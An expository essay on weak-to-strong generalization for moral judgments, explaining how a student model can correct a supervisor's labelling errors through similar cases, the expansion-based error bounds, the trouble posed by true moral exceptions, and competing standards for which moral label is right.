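# Can a Model Correct Its Supervisor's Moral Mistakes? Similarity Between Cases and the Structure of Moral Judgments

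## How a model can correct the supervisor that trained it

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model learns a task from the answers of a weaker model or a fallible person and becomes more accurate than that source. The source is the *supervisor*, the stronger model that learns from it is the *student*, and each answer is a *supervisor label*. A label might classify a film review as "positive" or "negative", or a description of someone's conduct as "wrong" or "not wrong". Some labels are mistaken, and the student is not told which. *Error correction* occurs when the student still makes fewer errors than the labels contain.

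A model's ability to correct its supervisor matters for ethics because nobody has an error-free set of moral labels to train on. Developers shape chatbots largely through human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers the reward model scores highly. Mistakes in their judgments pass into the reward model unless something in training removes them.

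Nothing in training seems to lead a model to correct its supervisor's mistakes. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to bring its predictions closer to the supervisor's labels, whether or not those labels are correct. If the supervisor has labeled an admiring review as negative, training penalizes the model, or student, for answering "positive". A large student also has ample capacity to learn a small supervisor's systematic errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its supervisor's labels should become a perfect copy of the supervisor.

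### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to study, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They started with a small pretrained model (one already trained on a large body of general text), trained it further on correct labels for a task, and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model on these supervisor labels. To find out how well the large model could do with a faultless supervisor, they also trained another copy of the large pretrained model on the correct labels, and this copy's accuracy is called the ceiling.

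Their measure of success, the *performance gap recovered*, is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the gain it would make with correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of cases right, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 70 percent. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly stays at 60 percent and scores 0. The score is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor and above 1 if it exceeds the ceiling.

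Burns and colleagues used only models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, which covered sentiment, common sense, inference between sentences and some ethics, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 percent. On chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, students recovered almost nothing under the smallest supervisors but more than 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. The third task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, using data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20.

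The low figure is discouraging because predicting preferences is closer to judging values than playing chess or doing most of the language tasks is. But it doesn't measure moral learning, because people prefer one chatbot answer to another for its accuracy, length and tone as well as for moral reasons. Burns and colleagues left the contrast between language tasks and preferences as an open question.

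Their students did copy some mistakes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if some of the shared answers were wrong. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, adding a training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised median recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On the preference task, additional training on the text of the conversations, without any information about which answers people liked, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points.

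Burns and colleagues also gave a reason to expect models to correct human supervisors less than they correct small models. The students in their experiments had not learned to predict the output of small language models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human writing, which is full of human moral mistakes. A person may therefore be easier for such a model to copy than a small model is.

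### What later work added

The basic effect has held up well on language tasks. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a version of Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise a version of Llama 3 with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. On four others, every model was already close to perfect.

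A student's ability to correct its supervisor seems to depend in good part on what it learned before training on the supervisor's labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining, and trained each on a weaker model's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest versions failed to beat the supervisor, but later ones did, before levelling off short of perfection. On the harmlessness data, the Pythia students' success tracked how easily a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from their internal states before this training. That fits a suggestion by Burns and colleagues that supervisor labels mostly draw out a distinction the student already has. If so, a student that hasn't learned a moral distinction has little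 basis for correcting its supervisor's mistakes about it.

Later results on preferences are more mixed than the original 10 percent. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained students from two families of models on six datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. Plain training on supervisor labels recovered between minus 89 percent and about 1,000 percent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The top figure is mostly an artifact of dividing by a very small gap, since the student gained 0.82 percentage points but the supervisor was less than a tenth of a point below the ceiling. More worryingly, the students' average shortfall from the ceiling grew from about 1 point to more than 6 when they were tested on other datasets about the same broad quality. Most of that loss also appeared in students trained on correct labels, so weak supervision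 explains only a small part of it. The datasets apparently differ in what counts as helpful.

Better methods can recover far more. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods on a chat-preference task and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI research agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then found a method that recovered 0.97. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit answers for scoring against the test data as often as they liked. But the method also worked on other tasks, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. In a trial with a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. For tasks that don't involve values, *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that predicts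 which of the supervisor's labels are reliable. On knowledge questions, mathematics and chess, students trained only on those labels were nearly as accurate as they would have been with correct labels. The network needs some correct labels for its own training, and these are hard to get for contested moral questions.

### Correction through neighbors

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers one leading explanation of how a student model can correct its supervisor's mistakes. In its account, the cases that the supervisor labels wrongly have many neighbors, or similar cases, that it labels correctly. A student that treats neighbors alike cannot reproduce the wrong labels without also getting those neighbors wrong.

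Suppose a supervisor labels ten similar, favorable film reviews, marking eight positive and, by mistake, two negative. Suppose also that the student cannot easily tell the two mislabeled reviews from the rest, so it gives all ten the same answer. Answering "negative" would contradict eight of the supervisor's labels, while answering "positive" would contradict only two. Training favors the smaller disagreement, so the student learns to answer "positive" and gets all ten right without detecting a mistake.

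The *neighborhood* of a case is the set of cases that count as similar to it under a stated measure. For a text, Lang and colleagues suggest its fluent paraphrases, or all the texts within a certain distance of it in a model's internal representation. The choice of student matters as much as the choice of measure. In one of their examples, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student given only the words that occur in each review can put all its weight on those two and reproduce the rule, including its errors. A student given a numerical summary of each review's meaning improves on the rule, because reviews with similar meanings have similar summaries even when their words differ.

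*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier theories that explain correction by something other than neighbors, such as the student's greater capacity, regularization (a restraint on how closely the student may fit its labels), or stopping the training early. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyze a simplified, linear kind of student that inherits whatever supervisor error it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two situations in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. How much a student can correct therefore depends on which of the supervisor's errors it can represent, as well as on the supervisor's average error.

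Attempts to use neighboring cases directly have had mixed results. EleutherAI predicted each answer from the supervisor's labels on the 50 nearest cases in the student's internal representation, and this did worse than ordinary training. Dropping the tenth of the training labels that disagreed most with such predictions did not help either. By contrast, one method that Wen and colleagues describe recovered 0.75 of the gap on the chat-preference task. It kept the half of the labels that scored best on four signals, including agreement with neighboring labels, but it is unclear how much that signal contributed. Ordinary training probably does more than take a vote among nearby cases.

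### The same pattern in a moral case

A moral version of this example has ten broken promises instead of ten reviews. Ten people each promised to meet a friend for coffee and did not come. Nine stayed at home because they did not feel like going out. The tenth stopped on the way to help at an accident and saved a life. The supervisor labels the nine "wrong" and the tenth "not wrong".

The example comes from W. D. Ross, who wrote in *What Makes Right Actions Right* that he thought himself justified in breaking a trivial engagement to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. In the version in *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties*, a set of university lecture notes, breaking the promise saves someone who would otherwise die. The promise still gives the promiser a real duty to turn up, but the duty to save a life outweighs it.

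If the student cannot easily distinguish the tenth case from the other nine, these labels look much like the labels on the reviews, with one label in a cluster of similar cases disagreeing with the rest. Training pushes the student to the same solution, so it classifies all ten broken promises as wrong and gets nine right, whereas the supervisor got all ten right. A method that removes labels that disagree with those of similar cases would remove the one label that carried the moral information.

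The tenth case and any of the other nine nearly form a *minimal pair*, two cases that differ in only one feature. Here that feature is the reason for not turning up, and it reverses the verdict. Minimal pairs also occur outside ethics. "The ending did not disappoint" and "the ending did disappoint" differ by one word and should get opposite labels, but students still do well on sentiment. The rescue therefore shows only that correction could fail for moral judgments, if such reversals are common and the student misses them. A student that groups cases by what people did, rather than by how the story is worded, may place the tenth promise among other rescues, next to the driver who ran a red light on the way to the hospital. "Not wrong" is the usual label there, so it would not look odd.

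Whether a student can correct a supervisor's moral mistakes therefore depends on three conditions. The first is whether the correct labels agree among similar cases. They did for the reviews but not for the promises, and where they disagree, a student that follows the majority will erase true exceptions. The second is whether the supervisor's errors are scattered among correct labels. Two mislabelled reviews among ten are easy to outvote, but a supervisor that thinks every broken promise is excusable would mislabel the other nine as well, leaving no correct neighbors to offset the errors. The third is whether the student itself treats similar cases alike. If it can pick out the two mislabelled reviews by some quirk of phrasing, it can learn the mistake along with the correct labels, but it must still be able to tell the rescue apart from the other broken promises.

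## What has to hold among similar cases for correction to work

The student labeled all ten film reviews correctly because each mislabeled review had correctly labeled neighbors and the student treated neighbors alike. Lang and colleagues define both properties exactly and use them to derive an upper limit on the student's errors. We can use that limit to work out how much agreement among similar cases is enough for correction, and how often the right label can still change suddenly from one case to a similar one.

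### Neighborhood, robustness and expansion

The analysis starts with a rule that assigns a neighborhood to every possible case. Any rule works as long as it is symmetric, meaning that if case A is a neighbor of case B, then B is also a neighbor of A. The neighborhood of a group of cases contains every case that neighbors at least one case in the group.

A student is strictly robust at a case if it gives the case and all its neighbors the same label, so a single odd rewording that changes its answer breaks strict robustness. Few real models would meet that standard everywhere, so Lang and colleagues also prove a version of their result for students that are robust on average. This version sets a tolerance, say 20 percent, and counts a case as robust if no more than 20 percent of its neighbors get a different label. Suppose a student gives a random case and a random neighbor different labels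 2 percent of the time. Then at most 10 percent of cases can exceed the tolerance, since a larger share would push the average above 2 percent.

Expansion depends on the cases and the supervisor's labels. Among cases with the same right label, such as favorable reviews, the supervisor labels some correctly and mislabels others. For any group of the correctly labeled cases, we can divide the share of the mislabeled cases that neighbor the group by the share of the correctly labeled cases that belong to it. The expansion, *c*, is the smallest value of this ratio across all such groups. If *c* is 0.8, a group with half of the correctly labeled cases must neighbor at least 40 percent of the mislabeled ones. The expansion cannot exceed 1, because the group of all correctly labeled cases can neighbor at most all of the mislabeled ones.

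Two restrictions keep this condition from being far too strict. It applies only to groups of at least *q* cases, where *q* is a chosen size, and only if some student of the kind in question could get exactly those cases right while being robust at them. The second restriction rules out most arbitrary selections. The version for average robustness also requires the expansion to still hold after removing a small fraction of the links between neighbors.

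### From agreement to correction

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 10 percent of the favorable reviews and the expansion is 0.8. Suppose also that the student gets 95 percent of the ones the supervisor labeled correctly right and is strictly robust at each of these. The reviews it gets right neighbor at least 76 percent of the mislabeled ones (0.8 × 95), and the student labels those favorable too. It therefore corrects at least 76 percent of the supervisor's mistakes.

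The student's total error is then at most 6.9 percent, made up of 4.5 points from correct labels it failed to learn and 2.4 points from mistakes it kept. If it had learned only 90 percent of the correct labels, its error could be as high as 11.8 percent, which is worse than the supervisor's. A student has to keep nearly everything the supervisor got right, because the supervisor's correct labels far outnumber its mistakes.

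Nobody can count how many correct labels a student has kept without knowing which ones are correct. The correction bound, Theorem 4.1 in the paper, therefore uses the student's disagreement with the supervisor's labels, which anyone can count:

e ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c) + 2an / (1 − 2a)

- *e* is the student's error rate.
- *d* is the share of cases where the student disagrees with the supervisor's label.
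- *a* is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half.
- *c* is the expansion.
- *n* is the share of cases at which the student is not robust.

All five refer to cases with the same right label, so wrong acts and permissible acts each have their own bound. Without any information about neighbors, the best bound would be *d* + *a*, because the student could be wrong wherever it disagrees with the supervisor and wherever the supervisor is wrong. Expansion lowers this bound by 1.5*ac*, and each non-robust case raises it.

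The theorem also requires that the cutoff *q* is below 0.75(1 − 2*a*) and that the student disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust at no more than (1 − *a* + 3*ac*)/4 of the cases.

In the example of the ten reviews, the supervisor's error is 0.2, the student disagrees with it on the same two reviews, every review neighbors every other, and the student is robust throughout. The bound comes to 0.1, although the student makes no mistakes. It is loose because it simplifies a tighter formula, which Lang and colleagues prove in an appendix:

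e ≤ [d − a(2k − 1) + 2kan] / (1 − 2ka), where k = c / (1 − a + ac)

This gives exactly zero for the ten reviews.

### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on the IMDb collection of film reviews. Their supervisor was the rule based on "incredible" and "horrible". The rule covers only 6 percent of the reviews, and the bound applies to that 6 percent. The student was a linear classifier that used summaries of the reviews' meaning.

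They used language models to produce neighbors by paraphrase. In one example, a negative review calls watching the film "an incredible burden", and the rule labels it positive. A first model rewrote the review without either of the two words the rule looks for, and GPT-4 then rewrote that version to include "horrible". The final version means much the same as the original, but the rule labels it correctly.

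| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Supervisor's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the supervisor | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Limit on the student's error (tighter formula) | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Expansion was high for negative reviews, and the student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on them. It was much lower for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the supervisor. In both cases the bound correctly indicated whether to expect correction.

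This is encouraging, but these are only two results from one dataset, and the student's figures are the worst from five training runs. On average, the student got 69.1 percent of the positive reviews right against the supervisor's 67.1 percent, a small gain well within the variation between runs. The expansion figures are estimates. Checking every group of cases is computationally infeasible, so Lang and colleagues used the lowest value they found among a handful of trained students, and another student might have given a lower one.

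For moral judgments, the more serious limitation is that the test left out neighbors with different right labels. When generating neighbors, Lang and colleagues discarded any paraphrase whose right label seemed to differ from the original's. They also ignored the term for non-robust cases when calculating the limits. For negative reviews this probably did no harm, since by the tighter formula about a quarter of the cases could be non-robust before the limit rose to the supervisor's error. But the test provides no evidence about domains where neighbors often differ in their right labels.

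### Where sudden changes of label do their damage

A *boundary case* is a case with at least one neighbor whose right label differs from its own. The broken promise that saved a life is a boundary case if its neighbors are the nine promises broken out of laziness. Boundary cases hinder correction by limiting robustness. A student that labels a boundary case correctly can be strictly robust there only if it mislabels a neighbor. If it labels all ten broken promises correctly, it gives neighbors different labels, so it isn't strictly robust at any of them. Boundary cases don't lower the expansion, because expansion compares only cases with the same right label.

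How many boundary cases the bound can tolerate follows from a calculation that Lang and colleagues do not make. Take a student that labels every case correctly. Its error is zero, and it disagrees with the supervisor exactly where the supervisor is wrong, so *d* equals *a*. Under strict robustness, its non-robust cases are precisely the boundary cases. With these values, the bound falls below the supervisor's error only if

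n < (1.5c − 1)(1 − 2a) / 2

Suppose the expansion is 0.8, close to the value for negative reviews. If the supervisor mislabels 10 percent of cases, fewer than 8 percent of all cases may be boundary cases. If it mislabels 30 percent, the limit is 4 percent. The theorem's other premises hold at these values. In the first example, the student disagrees with the supervisor or fails to be robust at no more than 18 percent of cases, and the theorem allows 28.5 percent. In the second, the figure is no more than 34 percent, and the theorem allows 35.5 percent. The cutoff *q* must be below 0.6 in the first example and below 0.3 in the second.

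These limits are low partly because the formula is a simplified one. The tighter formula gives

n < 1 − 1.5a − (1 − a) / 2c

which allows about 29 percent of boundary cases when the supervisor's error is 10 percent and about 11 percent when it is 30 percent. Here *q* must be below about 0.51 and 0.29. A less accurate supervisor leaves less room for boundary cases under either formula.

Expansion must also exceed a minimum. If it is two thirds or less, the simplified bound cannot fall below the supervisor's error, even for a faultless student and with no boundary cases. With the tighter formula, the minimum is about 0.53 for a supervisor with 10 percent errors and 0.64 for one with 30 percent. Clustered mistakes can easily bring expansion this low. If 40 percent of a supervisor's mistakes concern one kind of act that it always misjudges, and those cases have no correctly labeled neighbors,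 even the group of all correctly labeled cases reaches only 60 percent of the mistakes, so expansion is at most about 0.6.

Average robustness is a less strict standard, but it doesn't help all cases equally. Suppose the ten broken promises all neighbor one another. Under the strict standard, a faultless student is non-robust at all ten. With a tolerance of 20 percent, each of the nine ordinary cases is robust, because only one of its nine neighbors has a different label. The rescue is still non-robust, because all nine of its neighbors have a different label. Since the bound applies separately to each correct label, the rescue doesn't affect the bound for wrong acts but counts fully against the bound for permissible ones. A few exceptions therefore leave the guarantee for the common verdict intact, but the exceptions themselves may have no guarantee.

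Passing the test is sufficient for correction but not necessary, as the faultless student also shows. It has corrected every mistake by definition, but if 30 percent of cases are boundary cases, the supervisor's error is 10 percent and the expansion is 0.8, both formulas give a limit above 10 percent, so it fails the test. Failing means only that this theorem can't be used to establish correction. The bound also applies to a student with given properties and doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

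### An earlier bound for students trained to be consistent

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) had already proved a related result in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, and boundary cases appear directly in its formula. In self-training, a model learns from labels that an earlier model assigned to unlabeled data. Wei and colleagues analyze a version that rewards the new model for matching those labels and penalizes it for labeling a case and a slightly altered copy differently.

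They measure expansion on another scale. A small group of cases with the same right label must have a neighborhood at least *c* times as large as the group itself. Correction requires *c* to be above 3 and the supervisor's error to be below one third for every label. The student's error then satisfies

e ≤ 2a / (c − 1) + 2cμ / (c − 1)

where μ is an upper limit on the share of cases that have an altered copy with a different right label. These are boundary cases under another name. Wei and colleagues expect μ to be "small or negligible", which is plausible for the image data they have in mind, where shifting a few pixels doesn't turn a dog into a cat.

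Rearranging the formula shows that the student is certain to beat the supervisor only if μ is below *a*(*c* − 3)/(2*c*), which is less than half the supervisor's error rate however large the expansion. Wei and colleagues obtain an expansion of 6 for two artificial distributions. With that expansion and an error rate of 10 percent, boundary cases must make up less than 2.5 percent for the student to be certain to do better.

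The later bound allows more boundary cases when the supervisor is more accurate, whereas this one allows hardly any when the supervisor is very accurate. The bounds differ because the two theorems cover different students. Lang and colleagues take a student as given and ask how many of its disagreements with the supervisor can be errors. Wei and colleagues consider a student whose training penalizes it for treating neighbors differently, and at a boundary case this penalty pushes it toward a new mistake. If the supervisor made few mistakes, the new ones can easily outnumber the ones the student corrects. Penalizing inconsistency is therefore risky in a domain with many true exceptions.

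The earlier analysis also helps explain EleutherAI's disappointing attempt to predict answers from the 50 nearest training cases. Expansion is a condition on all the cases that could occur. The cases in a training set may be too far apart to be neighbors, but a trained network can still generalize across the gaps. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with an image generator. They searched through everything the generator could produce and found that images a classifier got wrong had close neighbors that the classifier got right. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. Poor predictions from the nearest training cases are therefore weak evidence against the neighborhood explanation.

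### Learning a harder feature from easier cases

A student can correct a supervisor's mistakes even if they are not scattered at random. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which both supervisor and student can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. The supervisor is fairly reliable on cases that contain an easy pattern and very unreliable on cases that contain only a hard one.

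Suppose a supervisor recognizes wrongdoing only by an easy pattern, words such as "stole" or "lied", while the student can also recognize a harder one, that someone is exploiting another person's trust. Some stories contain both patterns. The supervisor labels these correctly because of the words, and the student learns from them that exploiting trust goes with "wrong". The student can then label stories of exploitation that contain none of the words, most of which the supervisor mislabels. Shin and colleagues call the share of cases with both patterns the *overlap density*. In their simulations, a student trained with very few such cases struggled to learn the hard pattern and could even get worse at the easy one. As the share grew, the student's accuracy rose steeply and approached that of a student trained on correct labels. They also use overlap density to choose training data.

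This explanation builds on the neighborhood explanation. Shin and colleagues prove a theorem using Lang and colleagues' definition of expansion. The theorem requires correctly labeled cases with both patterns to have enough neighbors among mislabeled cases with only the hard pattern. Their explanation adds that two stories can be neighbors because they share a feature that the supervisor cannot see.

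The lesson carries over only if the hard feature supports the same label when it appears alone. Lying to a friend to get their money and lying to keep their surprise party secret both involve deception, but a student that has learned from cases of fraud that deception is wrong will misjudge the lie about the party. So a sudden change of label can cause trouble here too, when a feature's moral significance depends on what accompanies it.

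*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes much the same mechanism without defining neighbors. It follows a small neural network step by step as it trains on artificial data made of easy signals, hard signals and noise. The network's supervisor is a simpler, linear network that has to guess on cases that contain only hard signals.

In one simulation, 40 percent of cases had only easy signals, 30 percent only hard ones and 30 percent both. The supervisor reached 85.1 percent accuracy, about what one would expect if it guessed on the hard cases and got the rest right. The student's results depended on how many supervisor labels it had:

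- With 75 labels, it memorized them, mistakes included, and did about as well as the supervisor on new cases.
- With 2,000, it also fitted the labels in the end but came out ahead of the supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early on and then got worse as training continued.

Oh and colleagues prove that with enough data there is an early point at which the student labels every training case correctly, including those the supervisor mislabeled. They explain informally that its accuracy later declines because it soon fits the correct labels, so the mistakes drive the rest of training, and learning them undoes part of what it knew. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall on chatbot preferences. A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave weaker support. With 1,000 labels the student improved on the supervisor's 85.9 percent accuracy by 2.4 points, but with 2,500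 it gained only 0.7, and the variation between runs was often larger than the gain.

This theory relies on cases having something in common, even though it includes neither robustness nor a count of boundary cases. The student can correct a mistake about a hard signal only because the same signal occurs in many other cases, most of which the supervisor labeled correctly.

### Mistakes that the student cannot represent

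Theories based on misfit, the distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's, leave out similarity between cases altogether. In Li and Cai's main example, the student inherits only the supervisor errors it can represent, and it adds its own error if it cannot represent the right answers.

The student's gain is the supervisor error it filters out minus the error it would still have if trained on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor's average squared error is 5, the student cannot represent 4 of that, and the student would have an error of 1 even with correct labels. The student then ends up with an error of 2, a gain of 3. If the student can represent the right answers perfectly, its gain equals the misfit, which is how far it ends up from its supervisor. Li and Cai credit this result to Charikar and colleagues (2024).

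According to Li and Cai, several analyses from 2025 similarly find that a student inherits the supervisor's error on the features the two share and reduces it on other features.

Boundary cases have no special role in such a theory. A student that can represent why someone broke a promise can distinguish breaking it to rescue someone from failing to show up out of laziness, however similar the stories are. But it can also learn any mistake the supervisor makes about people's reasons. A student that can't represent those reasons filters out both the supervisor's mistake and the exception for the rescue.

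There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to chatbots. The exact results assume squared error and a linear student, and Li and Cai note that ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network is not linear. More importantly, without any correct labels it may be impossible to determine from the theory whether the student has improved. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisor and the student give the same answers and only the right answers differ. The student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first situation and 3 lower in the second, and no number of unlabeled cases would be enough to distinguish them. This is a serious obstacle for contested moral questions, because one would have to settle some of the right answers before knowing whether the student had corrected anything.

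### Does correction need agreement among similar cases?

A student can correct its supervisor's mistakes even if, under some reasonable measure of similarity, neighboring cases have different right labels. Suppose each story in a dataset comes in two versions, one in which someone kept a promise and one in which they did not, and that this alone determines the right label. If the two versions of each story are neighbors, every case is a boundary case, because its neighbor has the opposite right label. Suppose also that the supervisor mislabels one case in ten at random. A student that can look only at whether the person kept the promise will still choose the right rule, since any other rule would contradict far more of the supervisor's labels. It will therefore correct every mistake.

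The theorem does cover this student if similarity is measured differently. Lang and colleagues show that two cases can count as neighbors whenever they look the same to the student, which makes every student perfectly robust. If, among cases with the same right label, what the student sees is also unrelated to the supervisor's mistakes, the expansion is 1. In the example of the promises, all the kept promises become neighbors, the boundary cases disappear, and the tighter formula correctly gives an error of zero.

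So correction may still be possible even if there are many boundary cases under one measure, such as similarity of wording. But we can't defend the explanation by choosing any measure we like. If we counted all wrong acts as neighbors of each other, and all permissible acts as neighbors of each other, there would be no boundary cases, but a student could be robust only if it already separated right from wrong almost perfectly. A useful measure has to group cases in a way the student can manage without already knowing the answers.

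The neighborhood explanation therefore needs enough expansion and few enough non-robust cases under some such measure, but correction in general does not. The theories agree on a weaker requirement, that the supervisor's mistakes must be harder for the student to learn than the right answers, at least early in training. Neighbors with the same right label can make the mistakes harder to learn, as can shared hard features or a limited student.

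## Deciding which moral label is right when people disagree

Applying the correction bound to moral judgments requires first deciding which labels are right, because the supervisor's error rate, the expansion and the performance gap recovered all depend on that decision. This hardly mattered with film reviews, since readers rarely disagree about whether a review is favorable, but people often disagree about whether an act is wrong.

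Suppose a man refuses to lend his brother money for rent because the brother gambled away the last loan. Of 100 people, 40 think the refusal is wrong and 60 think it isn't. The supervisor labels it "wrong". The student, trained on that label and many others, answers "not wrong". Whether the student has corrected a mistake depends on what makes a label right.

### Five candidates for the right label

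The majority verdict is the easiest standard to apply. By this standard the student has corrected its supervisor, because 60 of 100 people agree with the student. Moral reformers can object that majorities have been badly wrong. A supervisor who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it would count as mistaken, and a student that adopted the common view would count as correcting the mistake. The result also depends on whose votes are included.

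A second candidate is the supervisor's considered judgment, the verdict the supervisor would reach after learning the relevant facts and thinking the case through. Philosophers call one version of this process reflective equilibrium. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) describes it as going back and forth between verdicts on particular cases and general principles, revising either until they fit together. By this standard, the student has corrected the supervisor only if the supervisor would excuse the refusal on reflection, whatever everyone else thinks. This leaves the supervisor in charge, which is attractive if the aim is to serve that person. But people whom the supervisor treats unfairly have reason to object, since a prejudiced supervisor may be just as prejudiced after careful thought.

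An ideal judge is meant to avoid that problem. This is an imaginary person who knows all the facts, is impartial and never contradicts themselves. A student corrects its supervisor by moving closer to this person's verdicts, though the supervisor might never accept the correction. Someone who thinks we owe more to family than to strangers could object that an impartial judge has already taken sides on the brother's loan. And because the judge is imaginary, no one can collect labels from them.

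Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. For realists, the right label is the true one. The student has corrected a mistake if the refusal really is permissible, and the student could be wrong even if everyone agrees with it. This standard is hard to apply, because our main evidence about moral facts is people's moral judgments, and the experiment is supposed to measure how accurate those judgments are.

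Finally, the right answer could be the whole label distribution, here "60 percent not wrong, 40 percent wrong". Neither the supervisor's "wrong" nor the student's "not wrong" matches it, although the student's label is closer. By this standard, the student corrects the supervisor if it predicts the shares more accurately than the supervisor's labels do. Reformers and realists can both object that the distribution describes opinion about the refusal without settling whether it was wrong, and the man still has to decide whether to lend the money. Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this standard either, since it assumes one right label per case.

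Researchers can compute only the majority verdict and the label distribution from votes. They can partly test considered judgment by giving supervisors more information and asking them again. When an experiment scores a student against the majority, the result applies to the other standards only to the extent that the majority is a good guide to them.

### Why the labels alone do not reveal the mistakes

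The supervisor's labels alone don't show which of them are mistakes. What people do depends both on what they value and on how well they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we cannot separate the two by observing behavior alone, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

They describe a person's behavior as a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The policy is the result of applying a *planner* p to a *reward function* R, written p(R). The reward function represents what the person values, and the planner turns those values into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to work out p and R.

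Any reward function at all is compatible with the policy. Whatever R someone proposes, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior anyway. The usual remedy in such situations is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. By that measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

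- The person values nothing and just follows the policy.
- The person values doing exactly what the policy prescribes and is perfectly rational.
- The person values doing anything else and always chooses the worst available action.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible account of someone's values from its opposite. If a planner p and values R fit the person's behavior, then so do the opposite values, −R, and a planner that reverses values before acting on them. The second account is almost as simple as the first because it adds only two minus signs.

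Armstrong and Mindermann discuss actions, but the same reasoning applies to a supervisor who labels 1,000 acts. The supervisor may sincerely hold every verdict, so that none is a mistake, or may believe the reverse each time and always misreport it, so that all 1,000 are mistakes. Both accounts fit the labels perfectly, as does a more sensible one in which the supervisor values fairness but is too lenient toward people who tell their story well. If a student contradicts the supervisor on 50 cases, we can't tell from the labels whether it has removed 50 mistakes or overridden 50 of the supervisor's values.

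Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, and people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias. This part of the argument is open to challenge, because an account can be very complex and still be the simplest one that produces the behavior. Similarly, in physics, "Nothing existed at first, and it is a law that all the observed events then happen" fits every observation, yet physicists do well by preferring simple theories. But this challenge doesn't affect the reversed account, which is about as complex as the sensible one. Two canceling minus signs make no practical difference in physics, but here they determine whether a machine helps someone or thwarts them.

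Most replies accept the result and add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral candidate who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Nobody concludes that the candidate wanted to miss it, because we know that people underestimate how long work takes. Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. In tests on simulated agents moving around a grid, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network they used planned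 inaccurately, and this reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it.

Other work specifies the possible biases in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences, false beliefs and biases together, starting from a model of how people overvalue immediate rewards. A few actions often fit several explanations. *Human irrationality* (2021) adds that a person's mistakes give extra information about what they want, provided the model of those mistakes is correct. Wrongly assuming that the person is rational can be worse than learning nothing from their behavior.

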